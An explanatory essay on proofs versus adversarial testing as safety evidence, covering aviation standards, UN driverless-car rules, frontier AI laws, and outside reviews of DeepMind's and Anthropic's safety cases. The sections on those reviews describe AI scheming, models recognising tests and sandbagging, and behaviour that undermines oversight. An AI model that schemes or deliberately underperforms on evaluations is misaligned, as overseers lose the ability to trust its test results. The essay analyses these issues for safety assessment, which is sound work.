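The developer writes a security target, which lists the threats, the assumptions and the functions to be evaluated. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached Evaluation Assurance Level 4 (EAL4) in 2002 against requirements meant for a well-managed community of non-hostile users. A buyer who knew only the level could easily have expected protection from hostile users.

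### Replacing some tests in aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, has a formal methods supplement, DO-333, that lets developers replace some reviews and tests with proofs. A proof can cover every input to a small routine, not just the ones selected for a test. Airbus used proofs instead of unit tests for some of the A380's software.

DO-333 requires a formal method to use notation with a precise mathematical meaning and to be sound, which means it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must state and justify every assumption, such as the range of a sensor reading or the behaviour of the processor. A proof tool that replaces tests must go through its own qualification process.

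Testers record which parts of a program their tests have exercised, and an untouched part may point to a missing requirement or to code that nobody asked for. A proof doesn't run the program, so replacing tests with a proof removes this check. To guard against specifications that are correct but too narrow, DO-333 requires other evidence that the requirements are complete, that the analysis covers each of them, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or superfluous code.

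Some tests on the target computer are still required, because a proof about source code assumes that the compiler and hardware work correctly. Such tests would probably have exposed the byte-order bugs in the libcrux library, which appeared only on some systems.

Aviation's target is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. DO-178C requires more verification for more critical software, but it doesn't assign a failure rate to software at any level and leaves that number to the analysis of the whole aircraft. This fits Butler and Finelli's finding that such rates are too low to measure by testing. DO-178C also requires tests with abnormal inputs, but not with an adversary. A separate standard, DO-326A, covers deliberate attacks.

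### The UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of two instruments with different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own procedures.

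UN Regulation No. 185, the binding one, was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

Both instruments require a manufacturer to have a safety management system and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, then monitor its vehicles in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told delegates the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The rules don't require a formal proof, but a developer could use one as evidence, with assumptions about other drivers taken from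 IEEE 2846.

This flexibility makes sense for a car that will meet situations no test designer has imagined. With a fixed test, developers also have an incentive to design the car to pass it. But the flexible approach makes the reviewing authority's job much harder, because the safety case has no single number to check.

The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it had determined and applied that level, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). In the simulated crashes that Xiao and colleagues analysed, a manufacturer that used the Japanese model of a careful driver to set that level could call seven times as many crashes unavoidable as one that used RSS.

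The EU has had a regulation for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to its preamble on EUR-Lex, tests are not enough for such complex systems, so the manufacturer must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation suggests an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use other measures. That figure is one tenth of the human death rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated, and a hundred times the target rate they set.

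By the rule of three, a company would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to support the EU figure from driving alone. At 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo's taxis had driven by June 2026. A company that wants approval for a new vehicle can't have this record, so it would have to support the figure mostly with simulation and argument.

### American practice

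The United States has no approval system of this kind. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. Inside Global Tech reported that, as of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. Some companies write safety cases voluntarily, often using the American standard UL 4600.

In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked whether the draft global rules would be feasible, fit existing American standards and affect innovation. The rules fit awkwardly because American law requires vehicle standards to be objective. A braking test that every laboratory can repeat meets that requirement more easily than a reviewer's judgement of a safety argument. According to *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the strategy that the U.S.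 Department of Transportation announced in September promises the first federal standards for the competence of automated vehicles. NHTSA's own plans point towards repeatable tests of particular driving skills.

Such tests, which could include one with school buses, would be easier to enforce than the UN's safety cases. But Waymo's trial in a car park was about as repeatable as a test can be, and it still missed the conditions that later led a taxi to pass a bus.

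Reports on vehicles in use could fill part of this gap. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes requirements in the UN draft to record safety-relevant data and report "critical and significant occurrences". NHTSA already requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. That rule doesn't cover an automated taxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, which is why Austin's cameras were important before the Waymo recall.

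### What the frontier AI laws require

Nobody has a proof that a general-purpose AI model is safe overall, and no law requires one. The rules focus on testing, published plans and incident reports.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to conduct and document adversarial testing. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a framework for managing severe risks, evaluate their models, and estimate the probability and severity of harm, either numerically or descriptively. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

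California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any part outside assessors played in them. The law doesn't require particular tests or outside assessment.

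New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and have similar requirements. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state.

| Rule | Testing | Framework | Independent check | Numerical limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Evaluations, including adversarial tests | Required | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | None |
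| California SB 53 | Developer chooses and publishes a summary | Public | Developer must disclose its use of outsiders | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer describes its approach | Public | No yearly audit | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer describes its approach | Public | Yearly audit from 2028 | None |

A quantitative guarantee would limit the probability of a defined harm, and California's law comes close to defining the harm. It counts as a catastrophe certain kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify how improbable such an incident has to be. A legislature could easily set a limit, but at present no developer could show that its model met it. A developer required to supply a number would have to derive it from expert judgement, and the result might look more certain than it was.

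These laws mostly make a developer's promises public and enforceable. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without showing that the framework keeps the risk low, just as a proof checker can confirm a proof of the wrong theorem. Whether the Illinois audits do better will depend on how far auditors may question the framework itself.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

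One published safety case for a frontier model has had a full outside review. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and how it is being deployed).
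2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both steps are true, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) challenges both. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the review, using Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped create.

DeepMind supported its first step with the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. To challenge that step, the reviewers looked for severe harm that had needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, which is a counterexample to the premise. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. This is a weaker counterexample,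 because the loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm.

Both events were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could get a harmful change through on purpose. But a model with access to the same kind of update system would only need to get one bad change past review, and that might take far less stealth than the best humans are capable of. The reviewers found that DeepMind had supported its premise with little more than an analogy to human employees.

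For the second step, they asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the dangerous abilities than if it had them. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model performs poorly on these particular tests, and weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in deployment. One reason is that a model, unlike a drone's software, might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities agreed in Singapore, say that behaviours that undermine oversight, such as recognising a test, are a major practical challenge to safety testing.

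The reviewers also could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The case did not define "severe harm", and "internal deployment" could have meant a small research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard of a deployment decision. If it was only research, some of their complaints about missing documents are too harsh, but the gap in the first step remains.

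The reviewers' deeper objection is that tests of a model's behaviour aren't enough to support a decision with such high stakes. They also want evidence about the developer's processes and organisation, as in aviation and nuclear power. This is reasonable, but evidence about an organisation can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability either. The reviewers also tried a structured weighing of the evidence. The exercise helped their thinking, but they found its outputs "not directly useful".

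### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic words most of the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, as likelihoods, and doesn't claim that its models are incapable of harm. It considers severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training actually used, and tests of the models' alignment.

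Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but the reasons here may not be. If models can tell when they are being tested, the record of earlier models and the tests of the new ones could both look better than they should. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. Stating likelihoods in words rather than numbers also lets readers disagree about how much risk they have accepted.

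METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, though only as their best guess. They credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

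That agreement is little reassurance about future models. The low estimate might carry over to a more capable model if it were due to the safeguards, but it reflects the current model's limited capability, which can change with the next release. The reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly pointed out that it relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are actively trying to give them.

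For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

METR received extensive private data for its next review, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The public could see less of the reasoning this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted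 most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Another group with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and outsiders can't judge which would be right. DARPA's testers had deep access too, but anyone who doubts the seL4 proofs can download and check them. If evidence has to stay secret, Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer disclose its existence, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. A second reviewer with full access would also help, since readers would learn whether the two agreed.

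### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think tests and reviews like these will never be enough for very capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes requiring a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. The guarantee could be a bound on probability:

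P(unacceptable outcome, according to the world model) ≤ ε

where ε is a risk that society has agreed to accept. Testing cannot supply such a bound for a system that may meet new situations or adversaries, and a proof doesn't depend on whether the AI knows it is being tested. The proposal also moves the burden of proof, so that the developer has to show safety before deployment instead of waiting for a red team to find danger.

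The dispute is mainly about the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model people, living cells or societies precisely enough for a proof to rule out the harms people fear most. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the current state of the world. Physical devices also break, and people tamper with them.

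Supporters can reply that a model can be useful without being complete. It can allow for a wide range of behaviour, as RSS does by allowing the car in front to brake at any rate up to a stated limit. The guarantee then covers every case in that range. Supporters can also start with narrow tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models.

The British research agency ARIA has been testing this idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. ARIA originally planned for AI systems to help experts write world models and specifications, and for a "gatekeeper" to let another AI act only when its plans came with a valid proof. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its planned separate machine-learning effort because general-purpose models were improving so quickly. It concentrated on the mathematical tools instead. The programme has not produced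 a guarantee for a general-purpose model, but its narrower tools may still be useful without one.

Progress in AI has helped the supporters with the proofs, which are now much less likely to be the obstacle. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed the Lean community's checks in November 2026, and AI can now verify production cryptographic code for a few hundred dollars. AI progress has helped less with the safety rules and the world model. RoboGuard's automatically written rules failed to treat a hammer as a weapon, and RSS, whose world model fits in one line of algebra, gives an unsafe distance for a car with worn tyres.

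The critics are right about open-ended goals such as "cause no serious harm", which nobody has come close to specifying adequately. They are less convincing about software that must keep two programs apart, where a short, precise specification has already withstood a professional attack. Experiments could settle the disagreement about tasks between these extremes. Supporters could publish a world model and specification for one such task, and an independent red team could look for harm that both allow.

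### Requiring both, and what it costs

One reason to make developers supply both kinds of evidence is that a company that can choose will tend to cite whichever is more flattering, as Waymo did when it answered questions about school buses with its overall crash record. To supply a proof, the developer also has to list its assumptions, which gives the red team something specific to attack. The Common Criteria already require both at the top levels, where the same laboratory examines the formal design and attempts the attacks.

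Proofs used to take a lot of labor. The original proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI has sharply reduced that labor for some software, but a person still has to decide whether the specification is right. Requiring a proof can also make a product worse. For example, the verified certifier for image classifiers handled only a simple type of network, whose certified accuracy on small photographs was less than half of what more advanced networks had reached.

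Time is a bigger problem for frontier AI. Barrett and colleagues took three months over one round of review, and a developer may release a new model in that time. A regulator could limit the delay by having reviewers start during development, as DARPA's testers did, and by requiring a fresh review only for the parts of the argument that a new model affects. Independent evaluators with enough skill and access are also scarce, and requiring more reviews than they can do well will produce shallow ones.

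Badly written requirements could be worse than none. If a rule requires only "a proof" or "a red team", a developer can comply by proving something trivial or hiring a weak team. The rule therefore has to specify the attackers' skill, time and access, much as the Common Criteria do, and let reviewers reject a proof that leaves out the harm that matters.

For frontier AI, a workable version would require proofs only where a precise specification exists. Good candidates include the software that isolates a model from the rest of a company's network and the access controls on the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Claims about the model's own behaviour would still rest on adversarial testing, and the developer would have to publish which kind of evidence supports each of its safety claims.
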